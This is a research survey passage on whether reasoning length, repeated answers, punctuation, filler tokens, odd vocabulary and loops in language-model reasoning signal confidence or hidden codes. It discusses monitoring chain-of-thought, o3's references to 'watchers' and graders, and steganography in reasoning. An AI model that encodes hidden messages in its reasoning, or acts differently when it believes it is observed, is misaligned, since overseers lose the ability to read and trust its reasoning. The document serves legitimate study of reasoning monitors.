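There is direct evidence that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 use long runs of repeated symbols as a workspace, which was only a conjecture for the small networks in the signalling games. Filler is therefore a useful baseline for studies of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, because some of the benefit of any extra text may come from the added token positions.

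The distinction depends on the experimenters fixing the number of dots. If the model chose the number, the count could be a by-product of how hard the problem is, or even a code, and researchers would have to check what the count predicts and who uses it.

### Punctuation as a place to keep information

Commas and full stops are far more common in ordinary text than long rows of dots. Two studies from 2025 suggest that some language models also store information about the surrounding text at comma and full-stop tokens.

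In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to take the original's internal states at a single token and reconstruct all the text before that token. The reconstruction worked best from punctuation and words such as "the", and worst from nouns. This held for models of several sizes from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted such tokens from test questions. Without punctuation, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.0 to 41.9 percent. Without punctuation and common function words, it fell to 35.1 percent. Deleting these tokens removes places to keep information, but it also makes the text less natural and sometimes changes its meaning, so the lost storage may not explain the whole drop. To reduce this problem, the researchers had GPT-4o delete only the tokens it judged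 safe to remove, and accuracy still fell to 40.3 percent.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) erased models' internal states while leaving the text intact. They trained three models to answer questions such as whether Harry is round, given that Harry is tall and tall people are round. In each layer, they first set the states at full stops and question marks to zero, then kept only those states and set the rest to zero. In 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, accuracy collapsed without the punctuation states and stayed high with only them, so in those layers the punctuation states held the information the model needed. The same was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in Gemma.

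Part of the GPT-2 result may simply reflect the question mark's position at the end of the question, where a model that is about to answer would gather information anyway. That explanation doesn't apply to full stops in the middle of the text. When Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first full stop with one from another text, GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model sometimes answered as if they had read the other text's first sentence. The effect peaked at the fifth layer in both models. In the DeepSeek model, it occurred in about 60 percent of cases at that layer and about 20 percent at other layers. In Gemma, the same replacement had almost no effect.

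## Longer reasoning and repeated answers as signs of low confidence

In the filler experiments, researchers chose the number of dots, so it provided no information about the model. A model that reasons in words determines the length of its own reasoning, and in most tests it writes more when its answer is wrong. Reasoning models also tend to reach an answer, write "wait", and then reach the same answer again, sometimes a dozen times. Both behaviors seem to indicate low confidence, and the evidence partly supports this interpretation.

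Before reasoning models became common, researchers had already noticed that language models use more words when they are uncertain. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 models to answer questions from five datasets as concisely as possible. The models often added words anyway, by repeating the question, hedging or listing several possibilities. GPT-4 did so in about half of its answers. Wordy answers were less accurate than short ones, by 27.6 points on one dataset, and the models were less certain when their answers were wordy. The researchers call this habit verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure. Some of the extra length has a simpler explanation, which is that listing three possible answers takes more words than giving one.

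### Scoring length with AUROC

The usual score for a signal like this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For length, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer chain of thought than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a model gives three right answers, with traces of 400, 700 and 1,200 tokens, and two wrong answers, with traces of 900 and 2,000. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The 2,000-token trace is longer than all three right ones, and the 900-token trace is longer than two of them. The wrong answer therefore has the longer trace in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect signal would score 1.

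In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had eight open models answer 1,171 problems eight times each. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929. The four models that reasoned before answering averaged 0.872, and the other four, which still wrote out some working, averaged 0.878. A program graded the answers by comparing them with the correct ones. This matters because a grader biased against long answers would make length look more informative than it is.

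AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so it doesn't show how many right answers a length limit would flag by mistake. The reasoning models got about 96 percent of the MATH-500 answers right. At an AUROC near 0.87, a length limit might flag 80 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 32 of the 40 wrong ones and 192 of the 960 right ones, so only one flagged answer in seven would be wrong. The flag would provide about 0.05 of the 0.24 bits of information needed to determine whether an answer is right.

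### Benchmarks where length works less well

On the four other benchmarks combined, the AUROC of length was lower for every model, by 0.079 to 0.220. No other signal that Althoubi compared in this way got worse for all eight models. Length still worked very well on some of these benchmarks, reaching an AUROC of 0.965 on AMC, a set of competition problems.

Pooling the benchmarks may weaken the signal, because typical lengths differ between them. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged about 16,000 tokens on the AIME competition problems and got 72 percent right. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it averaged about 9,500 tokens and got 63 percent right. A 12,000-token trace would therefore be short for AIME but long for GPQA-Diamond.

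The form of the answer matters as well. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on the mathematics problems, where the model had to produce a number, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Lucky guesses explain part of the gap, because nothing in a model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model has accuracy a, a random guess succeeds with probability c, and the model either knows an answer or guesses. It then knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and the highest AUROC that any signal can reach is

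K/a + ½ · (1 − K) · c/a

Gemma 3 12B got 38.6 percent of its usable answers right on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. By this calculation, it answered 18 percent of the questions without guessing, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and no signal could score above 0.735.

On some tasks, longer traces go with slightly better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) scores models on the causes and effects they extract from a text. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter. The correlations between length and score were weak for all the models. Writing more may simply help when there are many items to find, so a monitor would have to check whether longer traces go with better or worse answers on a task before using length as a signal.

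### Whether reasoning training creates the signal

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, had concluded instead that reasoning training fundamentally changes how length relates to correctness. They compared four reasoning models with a model from the same Qwen2.5 family that had no reasoning training, using ten datasets that mostly tested knowledge. Length predicted correctness only slightly better than guessing for the ordinary model, but it was a useful signal for the reasoning models, with an average score of 0.728 for one of them, OpenThinker2. Length worked about as well as asking the models how confident they were, and adding the two together beat either alone in 110 of 120 comparisons.

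Althoubi recorded a prediction that length would be a stronger signal of low confidence in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. The prediction was wrong, and Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary model, had the highest score on MATH-500. Althoubi attributes this to the answer format, because length varies little on multiple-choice and knowledge questions but a great deal in open-ended mathematics.

That explanation can't be complete, because Devic and colleagues gave the ordinary model and the reasoning models the same questions, and so the same format. In addition, all three of Althoubi's open-ended benchmarks are in mathematics, so the effect of the format can't be separated from that of the subject.

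The comparison between models also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning training. Two of Althoubi's four ordinary models are Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, so they have the same weights and training as two of the reasoning models. With the mode on, length scored slightly higher in both pairs (0.868 against 0.838, and 0.865 against 0.854). That leaves only the two Gemma models to test what happens without reasoning training. Althoubi describes them as having had none, but Google's technical report on Gemma 3 (2025) describes reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems.

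A model probably doesn't need a separate reasoning mode for length to be a strong sign of low confidence in mathematics, where it writes out its working anyway. On knowledge questions, an ordinary model may give a short answer however unsure it is. Reasoning training may matter more there because it leads the model to write out reasoning that can grow longer when it is unsure. Testing Devic and colleagues' pairs of models on open-ended mathematics would help settle this.

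The training method could also make wrong answers longer. GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, divides the feedback on each response by the response's length. A long wrong response therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages longer responses when the model is wrong. Devic and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the division does not explain the signal, although both gains are small.

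The division seems to produce some extremely long errors. After training with GRPO, wrong answers to trivia questions averaged 2,846 characters and right ones 795, while the medians were only 836 and 631. With the variant, wrong answers averaged 1,314 characters and right ones 1,003.

### Difficulty as a rival explanation

Besides low confidence, the main possible explanation for long traces is task difficulty, since hard questions tend to get both longer answers and more wrong ones. Devic and colleagues tested this by sorting 10,000 mathematics questions into difficulty levels rated by GPT-4o. Length still predicted errors better than chance within each level, so it reflects something other than difficulty. It also reflects difficulty, since traces for right answers were longer at harder levels. However, the levels are coarse, and two questions that GPT-4o rates alike may not be equally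 hard for another model.

Comparing answers to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as the reason some are longer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small reasoning models and kept the problems that had both right and wrong responses. On the same problem, wrong responses were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens in one model and 5,910 in the other.

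Wrong responses may also be longer because some hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Such a response is both very long and wrong, whatever the reason it went on, and some are endless loops. In Althoubi's tests, under 1 percent of responses on MATH-500 hit the limit this way, but up to 11 percent did on AIME. This can't be the whole explanation, because Braun, Loose and colleagues, whose study comes next, left out unfinished responses and still found that wrong traces were longer.

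The model's path varies between attempts at the same question. An early mistake may lead to results that don't fit together, and the model then writes more while trying to repair them. The extra length would then be a sign of trouble in that attempt, not necessarily of low confidence about the question in general.

A problem can be hard for a model without requiring much computation. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) found that the length of reasoning traces was largely unrelated to the computational complexity of the problem, so a long trace is poor evidence that a problem needed many steps.

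### Adding text without adding information

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The median reasoning trace for wrong answers was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median for right answers, depending on the benchmark. The lengths overlapped substantially, so length is a weak guide to whether any single answer is right. Pooling models that usually produce traces of different lengths may have exaggerated some of the ratios, but length also predicted errors within each model, with an average AUROC between 0.677 and 0.701.

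Many other measures of uncertainty could depend indirectly on length. To check, Braun and colleagues sorted the responses into ten groups of similar length and calculated the AUROC within each group. The average across models for length itself fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as expected, because responses within each group varied little in length. Predictive entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, fell only from 0.673 to 0.658, so it contains information that length does not.

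The timing of uncertainty within a reasoning trace may give further evidence of whether the answer is correct. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarises how uncertainty rises and falls over a trace. These summaries distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of up to 0.807 on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles.

These findings don't establish causation. Length might itself make a model less sure, so Braun and colleagues lengthened the reasoning without adding anything relevant. They asked Gemma 4 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded its answers without any reasoning. They then inserted up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) before the same answer, and confirmed each time that the answer was still the model's first choice.

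Some uncertainty scores rose steadily with the padding because they add a small amount for every token. Others moved towards the value for the counting itself because they average over all the tokens. Neither change was related to snow. Braun and colleagues also estimated uncertainty from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, using directions associated with words such as "ambiguous" and "doubtful". This estimate changed modestly at first and then levelled off.

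In this test, the model's confidence in its answer did not fall in proportion to the number of extra tokens. But the questions were very easy, and the study used only one model. Counting also differs from real reasoning, which can introduce new mistakes as it goes on. The result is still a reason to distrust any uncertainty score that sums or averages over a whole trace, since padding can change the score while the answer stays the same.

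### The same answer several times over

A long reasoning trace often contains the final answer many times. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted answer proposals, which are sentences where a model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. They collected more than 9,000 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. They used another language model to find the proposals and checked its work against their own labels.

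About 87 percent of the traces contained only one distinct answer, and the average over all traces was about eight proposals. Traces with a single answer had somewhat fewer, as these averages show:

| Model | One distinct answer | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 8.6 | 16.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.0 | 11.3 | 23.5 |
| R1 Distill 32B | 4.7 | 11.2 | 16.7 |

Six proposals are therefore routine and give little evidence of whether the model has changed its answer, though twenty are a better reason for suspicion. Problem difficulty probably explains part of this pattern, since the figures combine easy school problems with olympiad-style ones, and hard problems lead to both more answers and more checking.

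Cheng and colleagues call the return to earlier work backtracking. At least half of the proposals in the middle of a trace came just before a word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm", compared with about 2 percent or less of final proposals. Some of this difference follows from what counts as final, because a model that writes "wait" and continues will usually propose an answer again, so the earlier proposal is no longer the final one.

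### What "wait" and "maybe" add to length

Words like these tend to appear where a model's next token is hard to predict. Devic and colleagues call them forking tokens, because the text could easily have continued differently there. For OpenThinker2, the count of a single such word, most often "maybe", predicted errors nearly as well as length did (0.724 against 0.728). The comparison is biased toward the single word, because the researchers picked the best one for each dataset after seeing the results.

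A long trace has more room for every word, so these counts may only be measuring length. Althoubi tested this for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The number of hedging expressions, including "wait" and "perhaps", had an AUROC of 0.807. After a statistical correction for length, it fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, and Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are a proxy for length.

It is equally possible that hesitation makes the trace longer, because each "wait" starts another round of checking. If so, correcting for length removes the effect one hoped to measure, just as comparing only days with equal river levels would hide the effect of rain on floods. The correction shows that hedge counts add little to length as a predictor on these problems, but it can't show whether hesitation causes the length or the length causes the hesitation.

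Results on other tasks are less uniform. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong traces after adjusting for length, model and question. On one set of puzzles, wrong traces contained more hedging, while repeated five-word sequences showed no clear link with errors. On another set, wrong traces contained clearly more repetition, while hedging showed no measurable link with errors. Repetition can thus provide information about errors that length does not, but anyone building a monitor would have to find out which kind to look for on each task.

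The word "wait" may also introduce a useful check. *SELFDOUBT* describes length as an inconsistent signal across models and instead proposes the ratio of a model's expressed doubt to its explicit efforts to verify the answer. This is sensible, because if two traces contain the same number of doubts, the one in which the model resolves them deserves more trust.

### Changing confidence to see whether length changes

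If low confidence makes traces longer, raising a model's confidence should shorten them. Cheng and colleagues tested this in four steps by changing the model's internal state.

1. After each answer proposal, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9.
2. They collected the internal states from 100 cases with high ratings and 100 with low ratings.
3. They subtracted the average low-confidence state from the average high-confidence one, which gave a direction in the residual stream.
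4. They added this direction to the model's state, or subtracted it, while the model continued writing.

This method is called steering. Pushing towards confidence after a mid-trace proposal shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and removed 4.18 further proposals. Pushing away from confidence added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case, as long as the push was not too strong.

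The confidence direction seems to capture something broader that also influences backtracking, rather than only controlling whether the model writes "wait". Cheng and colleagues made a second direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It changed the probability of backtracking about as well as the confidence direction did, but had much less effect on the confidence ratings, and the two directions were almost perpendicular.

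When the researchers steered gently from the start of a response, the effect was weaker but still present, and traces became 8 to 20 percent shorter. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, and for Olmo 3 on AIME problems it fell from 80.8 to 75.8 percent. Steering only after the first 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost average accuracy but lost about half of the reduction in length. Some backtracking evidently helps, especially early on, while a model is still choosing how to approach a problem.

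These experiments provide the best evidence that confidence affects length, because the question stays the same and only the internal state changes. They don't show how much of the usual variation in length comes from confidence. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that steering can change the internal state more than anything that occurs naturally. Without steering, in two of the models, a state's position along the confidence direction correlated with whether the model stopped (0.49 and 0.64). The third model showed no correlation.

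Models also stop reasoning for reasons other than confidence. Some traces ended with a remark that the model had spent a lot of time and would go with its current answer. These traces were long because the model was unsure, and it was still unsure when it stopped.

### How repetition inflates another measure of confidence

Confidence is often measured by the probability a model gives to the tokens of its final answer. By this measure, repeating an answer makes a model look more certain. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Longer reasoning traces went with lower confidence, as in the other studies. But the more often the final answer appeared in the trace, the higher the probability of its tokens, even when the answer was wrong.

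The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. If a student writes "so it's 42" seven times on a page, with crossings-out in between, a teacher might reasonably suspect that the student was unsure. Someone asked to guess the last line of the page would still confidently say 42. Similarly, the probability of the answer tokens measures how predictable the answer is from the text so far, and earlier repetitions of the answer make it very predictable.

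Welch and colleagues then tested whether the repetitions were responsible. They took 3,900 traces in which Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned its final answer, masked every mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. They scored each version by how well the probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.141 with the original traces and 0.475 with the mentions masked. Masking the same number of random tokens gave 0.210, and using no reasoning gave 0.498.

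Masking the mentions therefore caused most of the damage to the ranking in that experiment. The result is less clear for math questions, where masking random tokens also made the ranking much worse, probably because it destroyed steps that the answer depended on. Masking the mentions also leaves the rest of the argument in place, which can make the conclusion obvious without stating it.

Restating an answer also seems to make a model more likely to stop reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues added a confidently worded proposal after one that the model would otherwise have retracted, all three models became more likely to finish reasoning within the next 128 tokens. Adding a neutral sentence also made this more likely, but by less. So a model may start repeating an answer because it is unsure, and the repetition may then help end the reasoning, whether or not its checks found new evidence.

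A monitor can avoid this problem by comparing answers from separate attempts, which can't influence one another. For the two Qwen3 models on MATH-500, agreement among eight attempts predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.918 to 0.956, better than length did. Welch and colleagues also found that agreement still performed well with reasoning on most of their datasets, and that it was almost unrelated to how often an answer appeared within a trace.

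Agreement between answers doesn't guarantee that they are right, because several attempts can make the same mistake. Althoubi found that reasoning makes a model wrong less often but makes its remaining errors more alike. When Qwen3-8B got a MATH-500 problem wrong twice, the two wrong answers matched 38 percent of the time without reasoning and 51 percent with it.

### Length as a by-product

Length fits the definition of a by-product, because it reveals something about how an attempt is going and none of these studies found a model adjusting its length to inform a reader. People's use of length as evidence doesn't by itself make it a code. For example, developers of some reasoning models treat long traces as a sign that a question is hard enough to be worth training on.

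Repeated answers are a slightly different case because the model processes its own text as it writes. The masking experiment shows that earlier mentions of an answer change later predictions, so repetition affects the model as well as being visible to readers. Nothing suggests that the number of mentions represents anything, as seven marks might represent seven objects.

The length of a model's reasoning remains a sign of its confidence only while nothing else controls that length. The steering experiments changed the length of responses by more than a thousand tokens with little effect on accuracy, so a model could learn to be brief without becoming more reliable. If developers reward short traces, or a monitor rates them as more reliable, training may also shorten the reasoning behind wrong answers. A length limit chosen for one version of a model would then need retesting on the next.

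## Unexplained words and loops in the reasoning of deployed models

Words such as "wait" and "maybe" are easy to interpret in a reasoning trace because they keep their usual meaning. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, also used words in its reasoning traces that readers could not interpret, including "disclaim", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade". Users of o3 don't see these traces, but Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, had access to them through a joint project with OpenAI. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), the paper from that project, includes examples.

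### Words that multiply during training

To find unusual words, Schoen and colleagues compared each word's frequency in the reasoning with its frequency in web text from 2017, before language models wrote much of the web. Bronson Schoen described the results in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Early in training, these unusual words were about as rare in the model's reasoning as on the web. They became far more common during capabilities training, in which a model attempts hard tasks and whatever led to success is reinforced.

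The most common of these words varied with the task, with "illusions" appearing very often in some tests and "marinade" in others. For the same amount of reasoning, the words were even more frequent on GPQA's science questions than in Apollo's tests for misbehaviour. One would expect the reverse if the model were using them to hide bad intentions, since it would have nothing to hide when answering a science question.

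Some of the words are easier to understand than others. "Craft" usually appears when the model is about to write its answer, as in "let's craft", and Schoen still finds it in more recent models. One trace contains the phrase "inspect vantage of conversation", which might mean looking at the conversation as a whole. The same trace also contains "prior tasks across illusions foundation", which is much harder to explain. A new pattern appeared with GPT-5, which would end sentences with a gap and stray quotation marks where a word should be.

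### How often the words make sense

Schoen guessed informally that, across the whole vocabulary, the words make a lot of sense about a third of the time and not much sense otherwise. When the host asked what "illusions" means, Schoen added that the uses closest to ordinary English are the ones that make sense, such as having "illusions of passing test". He also warned of a streetlight effect, in which people find meaning only where they already know how to look.

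The true share could be higher than a third if the model uses some words in a consistent private sense that readers miss. It could also be lower, because people are good at finding meaning in vague phrases. One could check by asking several readers to paraphrase the same passages independently and measuring how often their paraphrases agree.

Other words in o3's reasoning have a clearer meaning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through o3's capabilities training. All three were rare at first, but they became more common and increasingly referred to someone or something outside the scenario that might be grading or overseeing the model. The model also used "Redwood", from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in connection with almost anything involving deception or safety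 testing. It wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in the five tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined.

These terms took extensive manual reading to find, while "disclaim" and "illusions" stand out at once. The strangest words are therefore not necessarily the most informative for a monitor. "Watchers might check" looks like ordinary English but reveals more about the model's reasoning than a line of "disclaim illusions" does.

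### Shorthand, leftovers or workspace

The words could be shorthand, like the abbreviations in a person's private notes. In that case, each word should express the same idea across tasks, and replacing it with a plain equivalent should leave the model's answers unchanged. "Watchers" comes fairly close to meeting the first condition. "Illusions" doesn't, because its meaning changes with context, although Schoen has never seen it mean something totally unrelated, such as a truck.

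Frequent reuse alone does not show that a word is shorthand. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model that learned to reason in abstract tokens instead of words. After reinforcement learning, it used a few tokens very often and many hardly at all, especially when it had a large set to choose from. The paper suggests that the model reuses certain tokens for recurring concepts. But the same pattern would appear if early habits reinforced themselves, as may have happened when language models gave several objects the same invented name. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to show that particular tokens go with particular concepts.

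A second possibility is that the words are a by-product of training. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. If a model happens to write "marinade" several times on the way to a correct answer, training reinforces the word along with the useful steps, and nothing discourages it. If so, the words should have no stable meaning, deleting them should do little harm, and another training run should produce different ones.

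The odd words could also serve as a workspace, as rows of dots do for some models. If so, other meaningless tokens should work about as well. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence against this. It gave models partial reasoning traces and found that the benefit came mainly from relevant content, and less from length or general reasoning style. However, those traces were ordinary ones. Testing the workspace idea on o3 would require editing its hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't do.

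Schoen's guess combines the first two explanations. He thinks that training, for whatever reason, makes the model repeat certain words, and the model then sometimes puts them to use. The host suggested that a penalty on length might have produced the clipped style. Schoen replied that the traces show little sign of brevity, since the models often copy the whole question word for word. His account fits the evidence best because it allows "watchers" to be shorthand and most uses of "marinade" to be leftovers from training.

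### Why training lets language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examine the leftover explanation mathematically. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E [ D( P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) ]

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a question x, π is the model's distribution, and E averages over questions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the model gives less probability to what people would write.

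They prove that drift has no upper limit when training rewards only correct answers, because the reasoning can change in any way that doesn't make the answers worse. Training a model to imitate example texts limits drift, because the model must keep giving those examples a reasonable probability. These results show what each kind of training permits, which may be very different from what it usually produces.

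Sullivan and Koller also prove that getting the highest possible reward requires ever more drift. They suggest that developers can't make a leading model's reasoning easier to monitor without harming its performance. The theorem doesn't support this, because their measure counts correctness as drift. Suppose 90 percent of people reason correctly about a question and 10 percent make a mistake. A model writes exactly like the first group, except that with probability ε it writes like the second. Its drift is

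0.9 · ln( 0.9 / (1 − ε) ) + 0.1 · ln( 0.1 / ε )

This value is 0.14 when the model makes one mistake in a hundred and 1.06 when it makes one in a million, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Yet every trace is in plain English and leads to its answer by steps a person would take.

Sullivan and Koller's experiments are more informative. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning in some runs and imitation of worked solutions in others, with five runs of each kind per model. They then tested how well other small models could predict the answer a trace was leading to from part of the trace, without the question. For Llama and Gemma, predictions were less accurate on traces from reinforcement learning than on those from imitation. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training,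 so Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to learn something new.

The comparison covers only three models, so the contrast between Qwen and the other two could have other causes. A muddled argument would lower the readers' scores as much as a new dialect would. After reinforcement learning, Llama got only 23 percent of the problems right and Gemma 12 percent, so many of their traces were probably muddled.

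The experiment also tested whether separate runs drift in the same direction. For Llama and Gemma, models from different reinforcement learning runs were worse at reading one another's traces than models trained by imitation were. This result matches what the leftover explanation predicts and suggests that a dictionary of one model's odd words might not work for its successor.

### Illegible reasoning and correct answers

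If models need the text that people can't read, deleting it should make their answers worse. Jose (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. In the main DeepSeek-R1 test, the open reasoning model answered 100 GPQA questions three times each, without seeing the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o then scored each chain of thought, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. R1 averaged 4.30, on a scale where 5 still meant moderately legible.

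According to Sullivan and Koller, removing the illegible parts considerably lowered performance, which they take as a sign that the text was useful to the model. Jose also sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. On many questions, the more legible answers did better or worse, but these differences largely cancelled out.

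The two results are compatible because deletion and resampling test different things. Deletion tests whether an answer depends on the text that came before it, while resampling tests whether illegible attempts succeed more often than legible ones. A model could need its illegible text to reach an answer and still succeed no more often than when it writes legibly.

Deletion can also hurt performance for reasons unrelated to any private meaning. The illegible parts may contain a few readable numbers that later steps use, or may act as a workspace. Removing an equal amount of legible text would be a useful comparison.

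A more serious problem is that some of the many companies that host R1, an open model, set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with Jose's code and a different host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and no trace scored above 5. By nostalgebraist's count, a fifth of the traces from the original host had scored 7 or more. The share of incorrect answers also fell, from 40.3 percent to 28.8 percent.

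The gap was widest on the questions with the least legible original traces, where 78 percent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent on the new host. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it selects questions on which the first host did badly, and a second attempt on any host would probably have looked better. The overall figures don't have this problem and are convincing enough.

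Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. Jose also said the judge had given some bad scores to text that was readable but hard to follow. Most of R1's gibberish thus seems to have been evidence of the hosting fault rather than of how the model reasoned.

Jose still maintains that illegible text may help a model even when legible text would help more. The new run doesn't rule this out, because it compares illegible text with good reasoning rather than with no reasoning at all.

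Bad hosting probably doesn't explain o3's vocabulary, which grew during training at OpenAI. But such language is hard to study elsewhere. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes difficulties in reproducing it in open models and the limits of using a language model as the judge. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that strangeness is a poor test for hidden messages, because a hidden message can look normal and odd text can be a harmless effect of training. They print a passage from o3 without concluding whether it contains a hidden message.

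### How a repeated phrase keeps itself going

o3's odd words often come in loops, and Schoen has seen the model break out of one with remarks such as "I'm going insane". Other models never break out and repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit.

Each copy of a phrase makes the next one more likely, because text that has repeated itself often continues to.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-4 chance of leaving a loop after every copy. It will always get out eventually, after three more copies on average. Now suppose the chance falls as the copies accumulate, from 1 in 4 after the first to 1 in 9 after the second, 1 in 16 after the third, and so on. The probability of never leaving is then

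(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · (1 − 1/16) · … = 1/2

so half of all such loops would go on until something cut them off.

Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each choice of token, also affects loops. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so it stays in the loop as long as repeating is even slightly more likely than anything else.

### How often models loop, and why

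*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on 60 AIME competition problems. It counted a response as looping if a sequence of 30 consecutive words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperature. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on R1's reasoning, looped in 76 percent of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 percent.

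Loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures, which most providers recommend for this reason. These figures are therefore much higher than users would normally see. In Althoubi's 2026 tests of other open models, endless loops could have made up no more than 11 percent of any model's AIME responses.

Small models often learn by imitating a larger model, known as the teacher. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4 percent. The small model can't have learned most of its looping from the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute it to errors in learning.

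One such error arises when the useful next step is hard to identify and repeating an earlier statement is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the right step 70 percent of the time and goes back over old ground 30 percent of the time. If the small model can't tell the right step from four alternatives, it spreads the 70 percent evenly over all five and gives each 14 percent. Going back is now the most likely single choice, and at temperature 0 the model makes that choice every time. In general, this happens when

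(1 − p)/n < p

where p is the probability of going back and n is the number of steps the model can't tell apart.

One example from OpenThinker3 fits this account. The model kept restating how to form a two-letter word and made no progress on the problem. When the researchers gave the teacher the text just before the loop, the teacher continued without getting stuck and made substantial progress, so the text alone didn't force the loop.

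Other loops occur when a model keeps making the same mistake. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, the same model made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the error. Pipis and colleagues reproduced both kinds of loop in small transformers trained to find paths through a network. Raising the temperature helped the models escape the loops, but OpenThinker3's responses remained longer than its teacher's, so the added randomness didn't correct what the model had failed to learn.

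Rewards can also cause repetition directly. Sullivan and Koller cite earlier work in which models learned to repeat a single token because an automatic sentiment judge gave such text high scores.

### What distinguishes a loop from a message

Looping is a by-product of difficulty and indicates it only weakly. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51 percent of its hardest problems and 13 percent of its easiest. If hard and easy problems are equally common, knowing whether a response loops provides about 0.13 bits of the one bit needed to tell them apart.

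If a model used repetition as a code, the number of copies would have to vary with the information it encoded. In an endless loop, the count depends only on the length limit and the length of the phrase. With a limit of 30,000 tokens, a 30-token phrase appears about 1,000 times whatever the problem was. If the model leaves the loop before the limit, one can test whether the count carries meaning by rerunning the prompt with different random seeds. A count that encoded a fact about the task should stay roughly the same across runs and change when the fact changes, while the count in an ordinary loop should vary widely from run to run.

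For repetition to work as a code, something must also use the count. Researchers could test for this by cutting a loop down to three copies, letting the model continue, and checking whether its later text or answer changes in a way that depends on how many copies they removed. A general improvement wouldn't be enough evidence, because shortening a loop may help the model stop repeating itself.

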